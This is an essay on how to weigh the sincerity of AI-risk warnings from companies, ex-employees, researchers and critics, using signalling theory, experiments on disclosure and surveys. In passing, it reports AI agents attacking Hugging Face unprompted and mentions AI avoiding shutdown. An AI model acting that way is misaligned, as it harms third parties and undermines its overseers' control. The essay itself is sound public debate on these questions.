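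*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general rule for this case. Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want. With a gap of 0.1, only two ranges fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. With a gap of 0.02, five fit, so the researcher can say much more. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the researcher can't credibly say anything. In this model, a public that suspects a company of mild exaggeration should distrust its precise figures but can still learn something from whether it sounds worried at all.

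In the same theory, however closely the speaker's and listener's interests match, there is always a stable outcome in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing this, says whatever comes to mind. Economists call this babbling. If the public treats all company statements as noise, the companies have little reason to make them informative.

A listener can sometimes do better with two informed speakers than with one. Wolitzky describes a case in which both speakers dread the same response, and the listener threatens to choose it if their reports conflict, which gives both a reason to be honest. He says the assumption of a shared dread is not necessarily realistic, and it hardly fits the AI debate, where one side often wants the response the other dreads. A simpler, related idea does apply there. When a company that wants new rules and a company that opposes them agree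 on a fact, neither company's interest explains the agreement.

These models assume that lying carries no direct penalty, which is rarely true in practice. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the opposite extreme, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie because listeners can verify what they say. Most real cases fall in between. A publicly traded company, for example, can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Giving outside evaluators access to a company's AI models would make its safety claims easier to verify, so the public would have less need to guess at its motives.

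### Costly signals and statements against interest

Speakers can make their talk credible with a costly signal, an act whose burden a sincere person would accept and an insincere one would not. The idea is common in the study of international relations, where leaders have reasons to bluff about their willingness to fight. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes two standard methods, sinking costs and tying hands. Leaders sink costs by spending something now that they can't recover, such as the money it takes to move an army to a border. They tie their hands by making a commitment that harms them only if they break it.

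CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI in 2023. It counted public promises to test AI models as tied hands, and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs. The credibility of such a promise depends on the penalty for breaking it. A company risks little by pledging to stop work under certain conditions if nobody else can tell whether those conditions hold.

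The shares Coxon gave up by leaving Anthropic two months before they vested were a sunk cost. Someone who wanted only attention could have waited for the shares and then written the same posts, so leaving early is evidence that he meant them. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

This signal is not conclusive, though. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he stood to gain if talk of doom raises the value of AI companies, and to lose further if it brings regulation that lowers their value. Someone might also value fame or a new career more than the shares, and Axios did not report how much they were worth. A costly signal can rule out one motive, here a wish to profit from Anthropic's share price, but it leaves others possible. Nor does the lack of such a signal show that someone is insincere. Axios noted that other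 AI researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested, but people can become worried at any point in a career.

A statement against interest works in a similar way, because making it harms the speaker. Courts admit some second-hand testimony that they would normally exclude, reasoning that people seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe them. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous systems and 900 safe ones, an expert whose employer loses sales whenever she raises an alarm might warn about only 40 of the dangerous systems and 18 of the safe ones. She would miss most of the dangers, but her warning would raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 69%, which is higher than the disinterested expert's warning raised it.

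A speaker's interest can be hard to identify. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. That sounds like an admission no employer would want, but someone who believes that fear sells AI will call it advertising. Either reading could be right, but a listener who chooses between them after hearing the statement can make any remark count for or against the speaker. It's safer to decide beforehand which remarks would help the company and stick to that. Coxon's comment that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is easier to classify, because it weakened his own case against the company.

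### When speakers declare their interests

Journals, regulators and broadcasters often require people to disclose conflicts of interest, on the theory that audiences will then discount what they hear by about the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this theory with jars of coins.

The 147 participants were students who acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more the closer their guesses were to the jar's true value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators read in a bold note under the suggestion that their adviser profited from high guesses, while others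 with such an adviser didn't know. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested value | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration over adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

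Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their interest was disclosed. Cain and his co-authors suggest that they did so because they expected their audience to discount the advice, and because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Estimators who saw the disclosure did discount the advice more, but not nearly enough to offset the added exaggeration.

The evidence about the advisers is stronger than the evidence about the estimators' losses. The drop in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Students also tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation therefore includes a second experiment with 261 people, which used the prices of real houses because they judged these more accurately. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they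 gained from accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden interest in high guesses and $255,000 when they had to disclose that interest in their own handwriting.

These advisers were anonymous and had no professional reputation to protect. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias as well as increase it. Disclosure reminds advisers of the norms around them, so it reduces bias where the norm is to put clients first and increases it where people are expected to look after themselves. It's not obvious which norm applies to a technology executive on a podcast.

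Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure appears most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Advice shaped by motivated reasoning is harder to discount because the adviser sincerely believes it. Even trained readers may not adjust for a disclosed conflict. Maderer (2019) reported on a study in which disclosing authors' conflicts of interest did not change how a journal's reviewers rated the papers.

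When an AI executive remarks that he obviously has a stake in the matter, he gives his audience a reason to discount what he says next, but doesn't tell them by how much. Although the remark is disarming, he sacrifices almost nothing by making it, so it shouldn't earn him the credit that a statement requiring a real sacrifice would.

### Would the same motive explain the opposite view?

Explaining a statement by the speaker's motive deserves little weight if the same motive would explain the opposite statement just as well. For example, a critic might claim that an AI company warns of catastrophe to make its products sound powerful. If the company had called its products harmless, the same critic could have said that it wanted to reassure customers and keep regulators away. Both explanations are plausible, and both rest on the company's wish for money, so that wish doesn't predict which statement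 the company will make and can't by itself explain away the one it made. It may still be a reason to trust either statement less, because marketing could have influenced the statement more than the evidence did.

Tobacco companies, by contrast, had an obvious financial reason to deny that smoking causes cancer and no comparable reason to announce it, so their motive predicted what they would say. Lawsuits later uncovered internal documents showing that the companies knew more than they admitted. Comparisons of AI companies to tobacco companies get their force from those documents as well as from the motive.

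It also helps to check whether the same accusation could be made in other fields. AI safety researchers can be accused of exaggerating danger to get funding, but so can climate scientists and epidemiologists who study pandemics, and many of their warnings were correct. Someone who accepts the accusation against one of these groups and rejects it against the others needs evidence more specific than the fact that researchers need grants.

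### Who speaks up and who joins

The people who take part in a debate are not a random sample, so the audience could get a distorted picture even if every speaker were sincere and unbiased.

Suppose some residents of a town think a bridge is about to collapse. They hire an engineer, print leaflets and fill the council meetings. Residents who think the bridge is sound just drive across it. The few who turn up to defend the bridge may be those who can't stand the leafleters. A visitor would find careful reports on one side and bad-tempered remarks on the other, whether or not the bridge was sound.

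The motivation gap argument, applied to AI, is that people who expect a catastrophe have a good reason to spend their careers on it, and donors who share the fear will pay them to. People who think the danger is small usually have other things to worry about. Those who write long critiques anyway tend to have another motive, such as anger at the safety movement, political loyalty, money or the fun of debunking, and it often shows in the writing. So although many critiques of AI risk are hasty or hostile, this is weak evidence that the critics are wrong. A fairer comparison would use the critiques that sceptics would have written with the same money and staff, though nobody can say with much confidence what those would look like.

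The gap doesn't favour the sceptics either. The scientists who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared more about the question than most of their opponents did, and they were right. It is also unclear whether paying hostile critics would make them more careful.

The gap also narrows once the worried side threatens other people's plans. Climate policy gave fossil fuel companies a reason to pay for scepticism about climate change. By the autumn of 2026, calls to slow AI down threatened chip sales and share prices, so sceptics of AI risk also had potential backers. Paid scepticism is likely to be more polished, but readers have to allow for the funder's interests.

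Selection also affects opinion inside AI companies. People who think that AI is a passing fad, or that building it is unforgivable, are unlikely to apply for a job at a leading lab. Those who join mostly believe that AI will be enormously important and that working on it is acceptable. Their agreement partly reflects who applied, and would exist even if nobody changed their mind after joining. This selection probably makes lab employees, as a group, expect faster progress than outsiders do. Its effect on their estimates of danger is harder to guess, because the labs attract people who want to make AI safe and put off those who think that nobody can.

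People who resign in public are a further selection from that group. Colleagues who looked at the same evidence as Coxon and decided to stay had much less reason to post about it, and far fewer people would have read their posts.

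## Checking the charge that AI companies warn for profit

Critics who think AI companies warn of catastrophe for profit disagree about where the profit comes from. Some say the warnings advertise the product. Others say they help the companies get rules that burden competitors, or distract the public from harm AI already does. The last two accusations are hard to reconcile, because a company that wants to shut out rivals needs legislators to pass strict rules, while a company that hopes to distract legislators wants weak rules or none. An accuser who switches from one to the other when challenged hasn't answered the challenge, so each accusation needs its own test.

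### Warnings as a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word criti-hype for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He meant criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns its promises into threats. Writers have since applied the word to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Vinsel's meaning requires no bad motive. If an academic believes a company's promise that AI will soon replace every lawyer and warns the public about it, that warning is criti-hype even if the academic detests the company.

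Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of danger help AI companies, because a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also seems to deserve an enormous share of society's resources. He added that the danger helps insiders explain why they keep building, since they can say that less scrupulous people would otherwise get there first. Seymour noted that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. He did not accuse anyone of lying, and thought that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believed everything they said. Serazio similarly wrote in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning of extinction can double as a pitch.

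Most companies don't sell products by warning that they are dangerous. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper to warn that its best-known pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He finds it absurd that AI companies talk like this and calls it "doom trolling". But Ford doesn't publish such warnings because frightened customers would buy another company's truck. Anyone who thinks AI warnings are advertisements has to explain why danger would sell AI when it doesn't sell trucks. One possible answer is that a fire risk only makes a truck worse, while an AI system that could outwit its makers might sound like a very good worker.

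If danger sells AI, investors should like the warnings, or at least not mind them. Reporters asked several market professionals about this in the week Coxon resigned, for Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said investors don't ask whether a company will end civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were looking at revenue, and that a company wants this kind of publicity before it lists its shares. The reporters added that the threat might help sales, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI.

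By contrast, the investor Paul Kedrosky said that some of his peers expected the talk to backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried less about extinction than about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that once wiped out much of the software company CrowdStrike's market value.

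These comments suggest that warnings of extinction don't frighten investors away. They are weaker evidence that warnings attract money, since most of the people quoted said that investors ignore the subject, and nobody measured whether the warnings led anyone to pay more for shares. Even if warnings were proven to raise share prices, that would not show that the companies issued them for that purpose.

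The sales explanation can also account more easily for an executive who says that AI is terrifyingly powerful than for one who asks for a law to limit how fast his company can improve its product. Technology stocks slipped in September when investors took the prospect of such a limit seriously. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that asking for a limit could still help sales, because a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. Albergotti may be right that some investors would welcome a cheaper race. But if racing and slowing down are both good for sales, the wish for sales can't explain why Dario Amodei chose one over the other.

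One can also test the explanation by comparing what people at the companies say in public and in private. If the fear were for show, they should sound more alarmed in public. Coxon reported the opposite in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. This is one insider's account, and he had just resigned over the issue. Internal messages would be much better evidence, as they were against the tobacco companies.

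*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined documents published by 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If talk of runaway AI reliably impressed investors, we would expect these companies to mention it in the reports that investors read. However, lawyers help write such reports and may prefer familiar risks. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not listed their shares when the researchers drew it in December 2025. The figures therefore show that large AI developers in general don't advertise this danger, but they don't cover the most outspoken companies.

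Another reason Seymour looked for a commercial explanation is that he thinks the danger is a fantasy. In his view, a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. He says researchers describe it as having goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, then mistakenly treat those goals as real causes that could generate new ones, such as avoiding being switched off. But a thermostat with a broken sensor can overheat a house without wanting anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without being told to, and the damage did not depend on whether they had goals in some deeper sense. Jones similarly wrote in October that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, although AI systems were already helping to build their successors.

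### Warnings that came before the companies

Alexander replied to the cynics that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be very stupid.

His best evidence concerns Amodei. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity. The transcript runs to 62 pages. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried that many organisations would develop advanced AI and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international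 body modelled on NATO. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money.

This rules out the idea that Amodei invented his fear to sell Anthropic's products. It also makes it unlikely that he thought up coordination between companies to protect Anthropic's lead, because he was promoting it before Anthropic existed. If Hedley remembers correctly, the colleague who cared most about money thought the plan was commercially useless.

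Early belief doesn't rule out later bias, though. Someone who sincerely feared AI in 2013 may still judge badly in 2026 whether his own company should be building it, which safety rules the world needs and how much delay is enough. Money can influence those judgements more easily than it can influence the basic fear. Amodei thought a pause in 2023, when OpenAI had the strongest models, would have made little sense, and he called for slower progress in 2026, when Anthropic was ahead. His opinion changed in the direction of his company's interest, but his stated reasons, faster progress and the July attack, also date from 2026, so the timing is consistent with both self-interest and his own explanation.

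Sincere beliefs can also spread because they are profitable. If alarm attracts investment, founders who are truly alarmed will raise more money than founders who aren't, and after a few years the industry will have many alarmed executives, all of them sincere. Alexander's evidence about what Amodei believed in 2013 can't rule out this kind of selection, because it would work best with people who had been alarmed all along.

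Alexander's reply does not refute Ben Goertzel's accusation either, for a similar reason. Goertzel's essay *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) describes self-deception, although its title hints at a calculated failure. Goertzel thinks that people have conflicting drives to look after themselves and to serve their group, and that they avoid the pain of this conflict by telling themselves flattering stories about their motives. On this view, Amodei's worry is real but mixed with self-interest, and he is not well placed to tell them apart.

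This is close to what psychologists mean by motivated reasoning, and it may well be true. But Goertzel applies it to everyone, including himself and his readers. If everybody's account of their own motives is unreliable, that is no reason to trust Amodei less than Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build human-level AI and rejects Yudkowsky's view of the danger. To use the theory against Amodei in particular, a critic would have to identify something he got wrong that a person with less at stake would have got right.

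### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, as independent experts and wrote that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander himself mentions. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), Hinton said he left mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. He is better evidence that someone can give up a position in the industry and keep warning about AI. The third godfather, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so a stake in AI doesn't lead everyone to warn about it.

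Alexander also listed people who had left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment. After Coxon's resignation, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. These people no longer earn a salary from the companies they criticise. But the labs attract people who already expect a lot from AI, so former employees aren't representative of researchers in general.

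Surveys come closer to doing that. Alexander cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes an earlier and larger survey in the same series, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% of them gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

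Fear on this scale among academics can't come from a wish to raise their employers' share price. However, Alexander went further and wrote that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside. Supporting that claim requires comparing researchers in industry with researchers in universities, and he gave no separate figures for the two. A survey made up mostly of academics doesn't show how their worry compares with that of company researchers.

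Comparing the surveys over time gives a rough test of whether the academics' fear came from company publicity. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In May 2023, between those two surveys, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a widely reported statement about the risk of extinction. If company warnings were driving researchers' fears, those fears should have risen. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the original two had similar opinions to the rest, so the change in the sample probably doesn't explain the fall.

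The surveys have weaknesses that a sceptic could fairly raise:

- Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand, so that people with strong opinions would not be the only ones to reply. About 10% of respondents said that they had thought extensively about the social impact of AI smarter than humans, which suggests that activists did not swamp the survey.
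- The money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both pay for work on the dangers of AI. Anyone who discounts company statements because of who pays should look equally hard at these.
- Other groups gave lower figures. In a 2022 study of forecasts for 2100, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%.

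In 2023, 68% of the respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. 55% said other people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers apparently think both that AI might destroy humanity and that the public worries about it for the wrong reasons.

AI researchers also disagreed about speed. In 2023, 35% said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI advanced more slowly, and 39% if it advanced faster. By November 2026, opinion seemed to have moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier work. The questions differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain, and the autumn's publicity may have contributed to it. Still,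 if most researchers in a survey want what Amodei asked for, his stake in Anthropic isn't needed to explain why someone would ask for it.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) wrote that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. A reader who discounts insiders' warnings for these reasons should also discount insiders who say that there is nothing to fear, such as LeCun. That would still leave the worried academics.

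### Rules that would shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. People with very different politics accuse AI companies of seeking it. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and complained that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Stoller (2026), a critic of big business, made a similar charge in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. He accused the executives of engineering "a slow-motion panic" just before Anthropic sold its shares to the public, and doubted that the companies had a sustainable business, since they compete with each other and with cheaper Chinese models.

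Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but supports regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage. The regulation he supports would force competitors to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf and Stoller reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite premises. Karpf describes a company that is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters, and wants to keep its lead. Stoller describes an industry that is probably losing money and needs protection. Either could be right, but the company's finances provide little support for an accusation that would stand whether it was thriving or struggling.

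A better test is to ask who would bear the burden of each rule. The table compares the effects on the leading company and one close behind it, for the kinds of rules that Amodei has proposed and two alternatives.

| Rule | Cost to the leader | Cost to a company close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests, audits and embedded evaluators | Small, if it already has them | Larger, if it has to start from nothing |
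| The same limit on everyone's speed of progress | Slower growth, but a safer lead | Slower growth and less chance of overtaking |
| A ceiling on how capable any model may be | Its lead, once others reach the ceiling | Smaller, because it can still catch up |
| Liability for harm that a company's products cause | Large, if it has the most customers | Smaller, if it has fewer customers |

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference between a speed limit and a ceiling matters. If the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and its rival's scores 80, a limit of 10 points a year keeps the leader 20 points ahead for as long as both improve at that rate. With a ceiling of 110 and the same rate of improvement, the leader stops after one year and the rival catches up after three. Both rules slow the frontier, but a company that wanted to protect its position would strongly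 prefer the speed limit.

The law that Amodei outlined in November falls mostly in the first two rows, where the leader suffers least. This is the best evidence for the capture charge, but it is also roughly what one would expect from a sincere company. A company that believes outside evaluators are essential will bring them in first and then ask everyone else to do the same, so the law will match its existing practice. A limit on speed is also an obvious choice for a company that fears AI will improve itself too quickly for people to keep up.

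The behaviour of other companies is more informative. If new rules would preserve Anthropic's lead, its rivals should oppose them, as Mark Zuckerberg did. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed slower progress, even though OpenAI is, in Karpf's view, losing to Anthropic. They may have feared falling further behind, or thought that agreeing in public would do them no harm. If the rules would instead protect all large AI companies from small ones, Zuckerberg's opposition is hard to explain, because Meta is very large.

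An earlier case also fits the simple version of the charge poorly. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies. OpenAI had opposed the bill, even though it addressed a danger the companies themselves had warned about. Anthropic pressed for amendments and, after the bill was softened, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's part leaves room for suspicion, since it helped weaken a bill that would have regulated it before supporting it.

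Karpf separately questioned whether embedded evaluators would restrain Anthropic at all. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answered that governments require those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He thought voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also cited the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it.

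Low pay for evaluators could do as much damage as their lack of legal powers. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will sooner or later apply for one, and will know this while writing reports about the company. Matching the salaries would probably require money from people who are heavily invested in Anthropic. A law making evaluators compulsory, like the one Amodei proposed in November, would address the lack of legal powers but not the pay gap.

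Karpf's criticism doesn't support the charge of shutting out rivals, however, because evaluators too weak to restrain Anthropic would also be too weak to restrain OpenAI or Google. It better supports the complaint that the industry wants to supervise itself. Karpf prefers a remedy from Lina Khan, who formerly led the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. She argued that the commission could enforce rules more aggressively and hold the companies liable for harm their products cause. Whether a company accepts liability is a useful test of its motives, because liability can hurt a market leader badly and does little to keep competitors out.

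### Distraction from present harm

In May 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch had made AI a common topic of conversation, Hinton's departure from Google and the companies' statement about extinction put the risk of an AI catastrophe on front pages. A month later, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* disputes. Many critics have since accused AI companies of talking about future risks to distract from present ones.

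Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, developed the accusation for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, which cast doubt on the harm smoking was already causing. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do the reverse by filling the debate with talk of future harm. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks.

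Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a law that threatened the companies' profits. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the companies' words about extinction and praising voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the act. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably saw how well the story worked and kept telling it, with no need for a secret meeting.

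The sequence fits the accusation, but AI also became far more capable between 2021 and 2023, which could have alarmed von der Leyen without the companies' influence. The broken moratorium is weak evidence too. People who want everyone to stop have little reason to stop alone, just as a country can favour disarmament without giving up its weapons first. Musk is harder to defend, because he founded a new AI company in the same year he called for the moratorium. Saeri and colleagues also found that large AI developers acknowledged discrimination much more often than misalignment, which is odd if the companies wanted legislators to forget about discrimination and privacy.

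Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose a convenient one afterwards.

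Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harm or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who read about extinction should be less worried about immediate harm. The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines.

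| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | Study 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
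| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would look significant by luck.

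The extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm show worry about it rising, though only one of these is significant. In the seventh, from Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance and looks like distraction. The drop did not reappear in the larger Study 3, so it was probably chance, although Study 3 included no Britons and can't rule out an effect specific to them.

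Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate harm clearly more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. This view may have changed since 2024. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. People who already take extinction seriously might react differently to more headlines about it.

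The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a person who worries about extinction stops worrying about deepfakes. They are much weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's version, which concerns von der Leyen and the AI Act. Participants could rate every danger as serious, but a parliament has limited time for debate and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation, and lists funding, expertise and the attention of regulators among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open. The experiments also cannot show what the companies intended, since a company might try to distract people and fail.

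Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for executives, more company control over the discussion, and legislators who concentrate on the future. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction was the cause, and whether it would draw attention from present harm. They looked at what politicians had done and found little support for the claim about legislators. Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content while vetoing the one about catastrophe, and President Biden's order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear for the rise in investment.

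The seven researchers conceded that people sometimes do have to choose between safety priorities. Someone worried about bias might spend a safety budget on cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter that called for a moratorium, so they have an interest in the answer. Readers can check the laws they cite, but a few American examples from 2023 and 2024 can't show what happened in Brussels.

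In 2025 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent holder of the distraction view, said publicly that he had been wrong about it, both for individual opinions and for the groups that lobby on AI policy. He thought that campaigners against present harm and campaigners against catastrophe had often helped each other since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to work together. Showing that he was wrong to change his mind would require records that legislators dropped or weakened particular rules about present harm because of talk of extinction. The AI Act is the obvious place to look, because drafts from the negotiations and letters from company lobbyists are on record.

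## Checking charges against investors, campaigners and critics

People who play down the danger of AI have interests too, as do campaigners who want to stop AI and writers whose work it threatens. For each, it helps to know what they gain, what they said before they stood to gain it, and how good their argument is regardless of the gain.

### Investors, chip makers and a rival

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that divides people who warn about AI into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from regulation. The terms come from Prohibition in the United States. Andreessen added that some AI safety experts are paid to spread alarm and that readers should treat their statements accordingly.

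By that rule, readers should be at least as wary of Andreessen. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is a major investor in AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put American AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, already above $100 billion in 2026. His earlier record offers little basis for comparison, because he has hardly ever judged a new digital technology without a stake in the business. He helped write a popular web browser as a student in 1993 and has made his living from software ever since.

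In the essay, Andreessen argues that AI won't decide to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code, without the drives that evolution gave animals. This is a weak reply to people who fear that AI could cause harm without wanting anything. His complaint that safety rules could create a cartel of large companies is much better, and anyone can test it on a particular bill by working out which companies would bear the cost.

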